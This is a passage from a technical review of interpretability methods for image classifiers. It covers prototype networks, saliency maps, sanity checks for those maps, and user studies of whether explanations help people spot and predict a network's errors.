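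For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the head with a prototype head of that species (similarity 6.499) and the wing with a prototype wing (4.392). With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the species' score. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and the score also includes the species' other prototypes. On cropped bird photographs, the version based on ResNet-34 was 79.2% accurate, compared with 82.3% for the same network without prototypes. Across six base networks, adding prototypes reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and improved it in two.

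### When similar images are not similar to the network

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" works only if the network's measure of similarity matches the viewer's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this match in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*.

They first made a ProtoPNet find a match where a person would see none. They took correctly classified bird photographs and changed each pixel in selected regions by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, too little for people to see. They chose the changes so that a prototype would match a different place in the image. In one example, the prototype of a bird's head matched the stomach instead, with a higher similarity than the head had before the change. The species prediction stayed correct.

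Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 images, trying the five most similar prototypes for each. They could move at least one of the five in 99.5% of images for a network based on ResNet-18 and in 93.0% for one based on ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Because the noise was designed for this purpose, the rates don't measure how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches.

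The other experiment is more worrying because the problem it tested could arise by accident, for example if the training images came from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files. People barely notice the difference. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test images with the same compression pattern, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test images. The networks had learned to use traces of compression to tell species apart.

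The prototype pictures did not reveal this. They showed heads and wings, and the matches looked sensible, but the similarity fell sharply when the compression was removed. The prototype was a real example that the network used, but a viewer could not tell which of its properties mattered. Training the networks instead on randomly compressed images of all species gave 75% to 78% accuracy on both test sets and made the similarities less erratic, though not fully stable.

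*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this kind of ambiguity by adding an explanation to each ProtoPNet prototype. A simple check is to alter one property of an image at a time, such as its colour, sharpness or compression, and see how much its similarity to the prototype changes. This can only find properties that somebody thinks to test.

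### Highlighting in the wrong place

ProtoPNet stretches its 7×7 grid of similarities over the whole image to show which part matched a prototype, so each cell covers a 32×32-pixel square. As with the readout maps of SENN's encoder, this makes the position look more certain than it is, because a cell's receptive field is much larger than the square.

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, showed how badly this can mislead. They added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The resulting ProtoPNet had clearly learned the square, because it recognised all the test stop signs that had one but only 6.5% of those without.

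If the highlighting were accurate, some prototypes would show the square and one could delete them. None of the ten stop-sign prototypes highlighted it clearly, though two seemed to include part of it. Deleting those two reduced accuracy on signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%, as intended. But when Gautam and colleagues retrained only the final weights, accuracy on these signs rose again to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other eight prototypes must also have contained information about the square, even though their pictures highlighted other areas.

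Their correction, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), replaces the stretched grid. It passes one prototype's similarity score back through the network layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution, until the score is divided among the pixels. In a second model, trained with the square on half the stop signs, the resulting maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square, some more strongly than others.

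Gautam and colleagues also tested the maps without judging them by eye. They started with a random image and copied in the pixels of a real stop sign, most relevant first. The similarity to the prototypes rose faster when they used the PRP ranking than when they used the stretched grid, so PRP was better at finding the pixels that mattered. They also found two prototypes that responded strongly to random noise. They then used the PRP maps to sort the training images automatically into those with and without the square. Four of the five main clustering methods they tried were at least 99% accurate, so someone could use them to remove the affected images and train again.

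Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, propose measuring the same fault directly. They change only pixels outside the highlighted box, choosing the changes that most reduce the similarity. If the match depended only on what is inside the box, the similarity would not change. In one of their examples, it fell by 75%. As a remedy, they suggest passing each image through the network a second time during training, with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalising any difference between the two similarity maps.

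### A 0 that counts towards the wrong class

ProtoPNet ties each prototype to one class. In the older design by Li and colleagues, training decides which classes a prototype supports, and the prototype that looked like a 2 showed that a prototype's weights can support a different class from the one in its picture. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) reports a clearer case of this mismatch.

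They trained a network with several layers of prototypes to distinguish 0s from all other digits, then copied its last four prototypes into a simpler network and trained the rest of that network around them. The simpler network was 99.83% accurate. One decoded prototype was clearly a 0, and the twelve test images closest to it were all well-formed 0s. Yet the final weights, converted to percentages, linked that prototype 66% to "other" and only 34% to "0".

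These percentages require the weight for "other" to be about 0.66 lower than the weight for "0" (ln(0.66/0.34)). Because the weights multiply distances, for an image at a squared distance of 3, this prototype adds about 2 points less to the score for "other" than to the score for "0". So the less an image looks like this 0, the more this prototype pushes the prediction towards "0". The other prototypes must outweigh it, since the network is almost always right.

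This is one prototype in one small network, and showing the weights next to the picture would reveal the contradiction. In another of the Madrid experiments, on all ten digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues set the prototypes to random values and never changed them. The network still learned to classify about as well as before, and the decoded prototypes were still sharp, because the encoder and decoder had adapted to the random points. More generally, then, a clean picture of a digit is no evidence that the network discovered a useful reference case.

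An attacker can also make prototypes uninformative on purpose. *Birds look like cars* (2025) considers one who has full access to a trained model and projects its prototypes onto unrelated images.

### Adding prototypes after training

Many later designs kept ProtoPNet's basic idea and changed the prototype layer. ProtoPShare and ProtoPool reduce the number of prototypes, ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and PIP-Net (2023) redesigns the layer so that the network can also detect images unlike its training data. All of these require training a special network. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduces KMEx, which avoids this by adding prototypes to an already trained network.

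KMEx keeps the encoder and encodes all the training images of one class. It then applies k-means, an algorithm that divides points into *k* groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its group. The final centres are the prototypes. KMEx discards the network's last layer and gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. Because each prototype is an average and not a real image, KMEx displays the training image closest to it.

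On seven datasets, this changed the accuracy of a ResNet-34 by at most 0.3 percentage points. The two classifiers can still disagree about individual images, and the prototypes explain only the new one.

The same study looked for prototypes that are not the closest to any training image. With ProtoPNet, which the researchers adapted to use whole-image prototypes, these made up 61% of prototypes on MNIST and between 16% and 70% across the seven datasets. KMEx had none, as expected, because k-means builds each prototype from a group of training images. ProtoPNet's weighted sum includes every prototype, so the researchers go too far in saying that such prototypes are never used. They do show that many of the displayed prototypes are not typical of anything in the data.

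KMEx doesn't change the encoder, so it can't correct a mismatch between how the encoder measures similarity and how a person judges it. If the encoder is sensitive to JPEG compression, the distances to the k-means prototypes will be too.

### Typical cases and distinguishing features

An ordinary convolutional network may already contain prototypes of a sort. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, consider networks that average their final feature maps and then apply one layer of weights. Applying the weights at each position and then averaging the scores gives the same result. Suppose two positions have channel values (1, 0) and (0, 2), and a class has the weights (3, 1). The average of the channel values is (0.5, 1), which gives a score of 2.5. The separate scores are 3 and 2, which also average 2.5. One can therefore regard the weights for each class as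 a prototype that the network compares with every position in the image.

These weights are poor prototypes. Their cosine similarity to typical images of their class was only about 0.5 on three datasets, when it would be close to 1 if they resembled those images. With one k-means prototype per class, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.93.

A prototype shows the typical features of a class, including those that don't help distinguish it from other classes. Suppose a network has channels for brown plumage, a white stripe and a yellow stripe, and two species have the typical values (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The classifier can tell them apart with the weights (0, 1, −1) for the first species and (0, −1, 1) for the second. The cosine similarity between the first species and its weights is only 0.22, because the weight for the shared plumage is zero. A k-means prototype for the first species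 would be (3, 1, 0), pictured as a brown bird with a white stripe. The plumage dominates this picture but doesn't affect the choice between the species, since it adds the same amount to the distance from each prototype.

A person can recognise a whole bird or a whole 7 at once, which is rarely possible with a hidden filter. But a prototype shows what is typical, including many properties that may not matter, while the weights show which properties make the difference.

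Boubekki and Clemmensen also applied k-means to single positions in the last feature maps. Each part of an image then gets its own prototype, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction. Accuracy on the bird photographs was 75.2%, compared with 79.1% for the original network and 66.4% for a ProtoPNet they trained for comparison. Including earlier layers gave more detailed maps but reduced accuracy to 52.8%. They describe the loss as slight, but that is hard to accept for the bird photographs.

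If a network compares by distance, some of the missing information is easy to recover, because a squared distance is a sum with one term per channel. In the example above, the two prototypes differ by 0, 1 and 1 across the three channels, so only the stripe channels distinguish them, and their filters are the ones worth displaying. Similarly, if a digit image's squared distance to a prototype 7 is 0.50, and one channel accounts for 0.49 of it, that channel's filters may show whether the missing property is the horizontal stroke or the slant.

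## What do saliency maps add, and what do they leave out?

A display of filters is the same for every image. It may show that an encoder has a detector for horizontal strokes, but if the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the display can't show whether that detector contributed to the error. A saliency map is computed for one image and one output, so it can at least show which part of that 7 mattered.

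### Gradients as weights for one image

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of an output *S*, which measures how much *S* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts with the case where *S* is a weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient at each pixel is then that pixel's weight, so the map is a picture of the weights and is the same for every image.

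ReLU makes a gradient map depend on the image. For two pixels, ReLU(*p* − *q*) has the gradient (1, −1) when *p* is brighter than *q*, and (0, 0) when *p* is darker. A gradient map is therefore the expanded weights for one image, without the paths that an inactive ReLU or max pooling blocks. This is why gradients for single images avoid the cancellation in the texture boundary detector.

However, a gradient covers only tiny changes. Take a unit that limits its input to the range from 0 to 1. For an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image *b*, typically black, to the actual image. If $g_j$ is the gradient at pixel *j* and the path has *m* evenly spaced steps, the pixel's score is approximately

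$$(x_j-b_j)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} g_j\Big(b+\frac{t}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

### Grad-CAM

Maps of single pixels are often noisy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional feature maps instead. Their starting point is a network that averages each feature map and then applies one weight per channel. As the previous section showed, one can apply the weights at each position first and average afterwards, so each position has its own score, and these scores form a map. Other networks have no such weights, so Grad-CAM uses the average gradient of each channel:

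$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k[u,v]} \qquad\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

Here *y* is the output to explain, $A_k$ is the feature map of channel *k*, and *Z* is the number of positions. The final ReLU keeps only regions that raise the output. Suppose two channels have average gradients of 0.5 and −1:

```
channel 1    channel 2    weighted sum    after ReLU
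4 0          0 2           2 -2           2 0
2 0          2 0          -1  0           0 0
```

At the bottom left, channel 1 adds 1 but channel 2 subtracts 2, so only the top left remains. Grad-CAM then stretches this grid to the size of the image.

### A map for a concept

The output *y* does not have to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues allow any activation with a gradient, which includes a SENN's concept values. The gradient of concept *i* is one row of the Jacobian that the stability term already uses in training. By the product rule, the gradient of a class score is

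$$\nabla f=\sum_i\theta_i\nabla h_i+\sum_i h_i\nabla\theta_i$$

A map for the class therefore blends the maps of all the concepts and adds a part that comes from changes in the relevance scores. The stability term penalises this second part. Separate maps show each concept on its own.

*Concept Activation Regions* compares Integrated Gradients maps for human-labelled concepts with maps for the class, on digits, heartbeats and birds. The correlations were weak, with absolute values below 0.25 on all three datasets. Most concept maps also differed from each other, with sensible exceptions such as "loop" and "curvature", which had a correlation of 0.71. This is some evidence that a concept map isn't just a copy of the class map, but it doesn't show that the concept map is correct.

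Grad-CAM is a poor choice for SENN's digit encoder. The gradient of a concept with respect to the last feature maps is its readout map, and Grad-CAM averages this map into one number per channel. Recall the two concepts for a top-right and a top-left corner, which use the same edge detectors and differ only in the readout map for vertical edges. That map has a column of 1s and a column of −1s, so its average is 0 for both concepts. For a squared-off 7, the two concepts have the values 8 and 0, but their Grad-CAM maps are identical:

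```
Grad-CAM,               position by position,   position by position,
both concepts           concept 1               concept 2
0.25 0.25 0.25 0.25     1 1 1 2                 1 1 1  0
0    0    0    0        0 0 0 1                 0 0 0 -1
0    0    0    0        0 0 0 1                 0 0 0 -1
0    0    0    0        0 0 0 1                 0 0 0 -1
```

The other two maps multiply each activation by its own gradient, as the Grad-CAM variant HiResCAM does. They include the vertical stroke and sum to the concepts' values, excluding the bias. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) describes the same problem with Grad-CAM in face recognition networks, which also keep positions separate instead of averaging them. Grad-CAM's maps of faces were spatially inconsistent.

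### Does a cell correspond to the pixels beneath it?

Stretching a small grid over an image makes sense only if each cell depends mainly on the pixels underneath it. We have already seen this fail in prototype networks. Zhang and Günther tested it on ordinary classifiers. They chose one cell of a 7×7 feature map and changed the image in many small steps to move the cell's activations towards zero. The pixels that changed most are those that influence the cell.

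When ResNet101 processed a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small area, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In the shallowest of three face recognition networks, each cell depended on a fairly fixed local area. In the deeper two, cells in the top row took much of their information from the centre of the face. A bright cell can therefore highlight the wrong part of the image, which is worse than the blurring that a wide receptive field alone would cause.

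These are individual examples, and Zhang and Günther don't report how common such shifts are. Their procedure also began as an adversarial attack, so it finds the pixels that most easily silence a cell, which may not be the ones the cell normally relies on. Still, the examples show that a cell in a deep network may not represent the patch beneath it. This is less of a problem in SENN's digit encoder, where a cell can't depend on anything outside its 16×16 window if the sizes assumed earlier are right.

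FAME avoids the grid by applying the same procedure to a class score and mapping the changed pixels directly. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, removing the 10% of pixels that FAME ranked highest damaged the prediction more than removing Grad-CAM's top 10% (0.43 against 0.27, where higher means more damage). Grad-CAM was slightly ahead when half the pixels were removed, at 2.26 against 2.17, so FAME's advantage is in finding the few most important pixels.

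### Small changes to the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised a different worry about saliency maps. They added faint random noise to an MNIST digit. The predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the maps from standard methods changed visibly. To measure this, they looked for the small change to an image that alters its explanation the most:

$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert}$$

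For SENN, the explanation *E* is the list of relevance scores, and the ratio divides the change in those scores by the change in the concept values. For saliency methods, *E* is the map, and the ratio divides the change in the map by the change in the pixels. If the pixels change by 0.1 and the map by 2, the ratio is 20. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used gradients to search for SENN's worst case. For the other methods, they used a search that needs no gradients, limited to 200 trials, or 40 for LIME, a slow method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered images. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than the other methods.

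The search, if anything, disadvantaged SENN, because gradients make it easier to find bad cases. But the two kinds of ratio are not in the same units when the concepts are learned. Multiplying all of a SENN's concept values by 10 and dividing its relevance scores by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the ratio a hundred times smaller. The comparison is fairer on the tabular datasets, where SENN uses the raw inputs as its concepts.

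It is also not clear that an unstable map is wrong. In the earlier example, ReLU(*p* − *q*), the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0) when *p* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.51. When *p* = 0.51 and *q* = 0.50, the output is only 0.01 but the gradient is (1, −1). Both gradients are correct, and the jump between them is a property of the network. Stability doesn't make a map useful either, since a blank map would be perfectly stable. But instability does mean that the map for one digit can't be treated as an explanation of how the network handles similar digits.

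SENN's stability comes largely from its training rather than its use of concepts. Without the stability term in training, its explanations for MNIST digits also changed a lot when the image changed slightly, and sometimes contradicted each other. Filter displays don't have this problem, because noise in an image doesn't change the filter weights.

### What if the weights are random?

A more basic requirement is that a map depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, from output to input. If the map for an image hardly changes, it can't be explaining the learned weights. They ran the test on a photograph classifier and on small networks for digits and clothing.

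| Method | How it works | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | as above | changed |
| Grad-CAM | as above | changed |
| Guided Backprop | gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back | hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | hardly changed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | multiply gradients by pixel values | signs changed, but the object remained visible |

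The last row looks as it does because multiplying the gradients by the image always removes the blank background and leaves the digit. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in an MNIST image have the values 0, 1, 1 and 0. A trained network might have the gradients 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which give the products 0, −0.8, 0.5 and 0. A random network with the gradients −0.6, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.9 gives 0, 0.4, −0.7 and 0. Both maps highlight the two pixels with ink. Only the signs show that the networks respond to those pixels in opposite ways, and many displays hide the signs by showing absolute values.

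Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but performed at chance on new images. Their Guided Backprop maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer might have mistaken them for sensible explanations. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

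*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found much the same division. All the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation were sensitive to random weights.

### The debate over the check

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question how much one can conclude from this test. They note that an MNIST digit is the only thing in its image, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may happen to do the same. Similar maps therefore don't prove that the method ignores the weights.

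They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop, which had failed in 2018, now passed, because its map for the trained network highlighted only the relevant photograph, while its map for the random network covered both. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map has to depend on the model, but consider the test too weak to choose between methods.

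Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that random noise gets the best score. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random picture each time would pass, because its pictures before and after randomisation would be unrelated. This gives noisy gradient maps an unfair advantage.

The other problem with the randomisation test is that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. An accurate map must therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also hid parts of images, ranked by importance, and measured the effect on the prediction. By this measure, Guided Backprop did substantially better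 than the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

Researchers still use the test, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. Binder's argument suggests that even "necessary" may be too strong, at least when only the upper layers are randomised.

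*Playing the network backward* (2026) tested LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, on 565 photographs. Both methods give one score to each superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. Even when all the weights were random, the outlines in the maps had a correlation of about 0.86 with the original outlines on two of the networks, although the ranking of the pixels had changed. The outlines come from the image, so they are not evidence about the network.

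*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. When only the final classifier was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.75. The study concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned. But the SmoothGrad correlation fell to 0.26 when the whole network was randomised, so most of the similarity depended on trained weights in the earlier layers, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

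### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a saliency map correctly ranks the regions of an image, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly lower the network's confidence. This tests faithfulness more directly, but removing a region means replacing its pixels, and any replacement is itself an image pattern that the network may respond to.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied how much this choice matters, using a vision transformer that classifies breast scans. They either painted patches black or excluded them from the transformer's calculations. The scores average the network's confidence as more and more patches disappear, so lower is better:

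| Order of removal | Painted black | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method did much better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that these patches look so unlike real scans that they disrupt the network wherever they are. When the patches were properly excluded, the maps did clearly better than a random order. The two best methods were too close to separate under either procedure, so the results are stronger evidence that the choice of procedure can hide whether a map works than that it changes which method is best. The network was also right on only 57% of the test scans.

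In the example malignant scan, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, including those from methods with mediocre scores, so a doctor would have found them all plausible.

For MNIST, black is the natural replacement because it is the background, but erasing part of a digit can create a different one. For example, an 8 without its left side looks like a 3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed a concept from a SENN's sum by setting its relevance score to zero, which leaves the image unchanged. This tests how much the concept matters to the prediction, but not what the concept means.

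### Concept relevance propagation

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only which parts of the image mattered. If it highlights the top right of a 7, the network may have detected the horizontal stroke, the diagonal or the corner where they meet. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) therefore also identifies which channel was responsible.

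Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output back to the pixels in shares, as PRP does with a prototype's similarity score. Unit *i* receives from unit *j* the share

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j*, $z_j$ is its weighted sum before ReLU, and $z_{ij}$ is the part of that sum that comes from unit *i*. Concept relevance propagation adds one step. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of all channels except the selected one to zero, and then continues to the pixels. The result is a separate map for each channel, with a number for how much the channel contributed.

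For the squared-off 7, the top-right corner concept has the value 8. The channel for horizontal edges receives 4 of this and the channel for vertical edges the other 4. An ordinary map would highlight both strokes together, but the new method gives a separate map for each. In this last layer, the two amounts are the channel contributions we used earlier to rank filters, here for a single image.

Achtibat and colleagues show what a channel detects using exemplars chosen by the channel's relevance to a prediction instead of its activation. This is similar to ranking a SENN concept's exemplars by θ*h* instead of *h*. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. The separate maps and exemplars pointed to channels for a red spot and black eyes on the head, but also for dotted plumage on the body, which contributed the most.

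The method can also distinguish channels that would look redundant from their activations alone. Four channels in another network all responded to buttons, with partly similar activations on the same images. Two of them, whose exemplars showed round buttons, supported the label "remote control" and counted against "laptop". A channel for typical keyboard layouts did the opposite.

In another example, the network partly recognised safes by a watermark on the photographs. Exemplars chosen by activation suggested that the filters involved detect white strokes, while those chosen by relevance showed written characters. One of these filters also helped the network recognise watermarked pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, but it responded to whiskers in pictures of pumas and to the web itself in pictures of spider webs. The filter is therefore probably better described as detecting white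 strokes, though the network often uses it to detect written characters. Exemplars chosen by relevance show how the network uses a filter, but they can make what the filter detects seem narrower than it is.

The viewer still has to name the concept by guessing what a set of images has in common. Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" rest on their subjective understanding of the exemplars. For simplicity, they also treat each channel as one concept, although they acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together. If a channel responded to both clocks and cauliflowers, exemplars chosen for the label "clock" might show only clocks, which would make the channel look more selective than it is.

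The method also doesn't show how a channel detects its pattern, but the filters can help with that. If a SENN misclassifies a digit, concept relevance propagation could identify the one or two channels that raised the wrong concept's value and the strokes that activated them. Seeing which arrangement of edges the encoder responded to would then require looking at only ten slices for each of those channels, along with the first-layer filters.

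## Which explanations help people in controlled tests?

An explanation can describe a network accurately and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by giving people a task with right and wrong answers, such as spotting the network's mistakes or predicting what it will do next.

A fair test should measure how well people do a task with the explanations. Asking whether an explanation makes sense is not enough, because people may find it convincing even when the network is wrong. The test also needs a comparison group that does the task without explanations, since people can learn a lot about a network just from seeing its predictions. All the explanations should come from the same network. If people do better with one network's prototypes than with another's saliency maps, the difference may be due to the networks. Few studies meet all these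 conditions, and none appears to have compared filters, generated images, exemplars, prototypes and saliency maps side by side.

### Spotting wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods with 950 people, in 19 studies of 50 people each. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. BagNet is a network that classifies a photograph by adding up evidence from small patches. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes.

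In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the explanation for a network's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues left out the species names to prevent participants from relying on what they knew about birds.

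| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked, when the network was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions with every method, and with Grad-CAM they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Grad-CAM's high score in the last column also needs careful reading, because when the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked them which species the network had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time. The heat maps seem to have helped people see which species the network favoured, and that species is the right answer only when the network is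 correct.

Even so, participants valued the explanations. On average, they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

The study also gives some evidence that people and prototype networks judge similarity differently. Participants rated how well each part of a photograph matched its prototype. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was only 0.06, and for ProtoPNet there was no significant relationship. Hoffmann's group had shown this mismatch with manipulated images, and this study found it with ordinary photographs.

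*HIVE* is less useful for ranking the methods, because the methods explained different networks. Kim and colleagues also had to simplify the prototype explanations. For example, ProtoTree's network has 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, although many of these networks do not work that way. The objection is reasonable, but showing everything might have overwhelmed participants. Even the simplified ProtoPNet study took them twice as long as the Grad-CAM one.

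A small successor asks whether more faithful explanations would help. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, built a bird classifier called IsoPartFormer, which computes the evidence for each part of the bird, or each pair of parts, from those parts alone. The percentages in its explanations therefore can't include evidence from elsewhere in the image. They gave 33 people versions of both *HIVE* tasks with this model and three other methods:

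| Method | Right species picked (chance 25%) | Right and wrong predictions told apart (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT (prototypes) | 39.4% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer (discovered parts) | 25.3% | 50.8% |

In the species task, IsoPartFormer significantly outperformed only PDiscoFormer. Its more faithful explanations did not help people notice errors, but the pilot had only 99 responses per method in each task and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The methods again explained different models.

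Some studies report only that people did better than chance, which can sound more impressive than it is. *EPIC* (2025), which uses prototypes to explain already trained networks, reports that users had significant confidence in correct predictions. Participants in *HIVE* also accepted most correct predictions, but they accepted most wrong ones too.

### Predicting what a network will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a fair test, though only for saliency maps. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with a network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some groups also saw saliency maps with the first five images, but nobody saw maps with the new ones, because a map might reveal the answer. The study could therefore test whether people had learned something general about the network.

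Each task had eight groups. Six of them saw maps from different methods, and one saw no maps. The last group saw sham maps, which highlighted whatever stood out in the image and did not depend on the network. If maps only made people pay closer attention, the sham maps should help too. In all, 1,150 people took part, and about 240 in each task passed the quality checks. These are some of the accuracies in the third round:

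| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| sham | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The network that distinguished huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. A map that highlights the snow makes this fairly obvious, and Grad-CAM helped most. In the second task, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as their veins and edges. Three methods helped significantly, including the gradient and SmoothGrad. In the third task, on kit foxes and red foxes, no method was significantly better than showing no maps.

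Colin and colleagues found that the maps' faithfulness, measured by removing the highlighted pixels, did not predict how useful they were. If anything, the more faithful methods helped less. Usefulness did correlate strongly with how different the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Snow and grass look very different, but a map that highlights the ears of both kinds of fox doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters. This explanation is plausible, but with only three datasets, something else about the fox task could be responsible.

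Adding concepts to the maps might supply the missing information. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *VisionLogic*, using the same kind of test with 465 participants. Their method selects a few features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then finds image regions where blurring switches a feature off. *VisionLogic* helped people more than two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, in all three tasks, and the advantage was significant in two.

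In the third task, which again used kit foxes and red foxes, people did no better with any of the explanations than without one. The comparison group was already right 84% to 89% of the time, so there was less room for improvement than in the earlier fox task, where the comparison group was right 59% to 62% of the time. This difference also shows why scores from separate studies are hard to compare.

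Explanations can also affect how well a person and a model perform together. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that lay people made more accurate decisions with concept explanations than without (*p* = 0.042). However, the test was one-tailed, meaning it looked for an effect in only one direction, and the result would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-tailed test. Experts who received concept explanations and could intervene on the concepts reached 75% accuracy, while those who also saw saliency maps reached 81.7%, so the maps may help beyond concept explanations alone. Letting people intervene did not significantly improve accuracy, and it could make them trust the model too much.

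Because studies with hundreds of people are expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict a network's output without using the explanations. If a model can work out the output from the input alone, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation helped.

### Finding a planted feature

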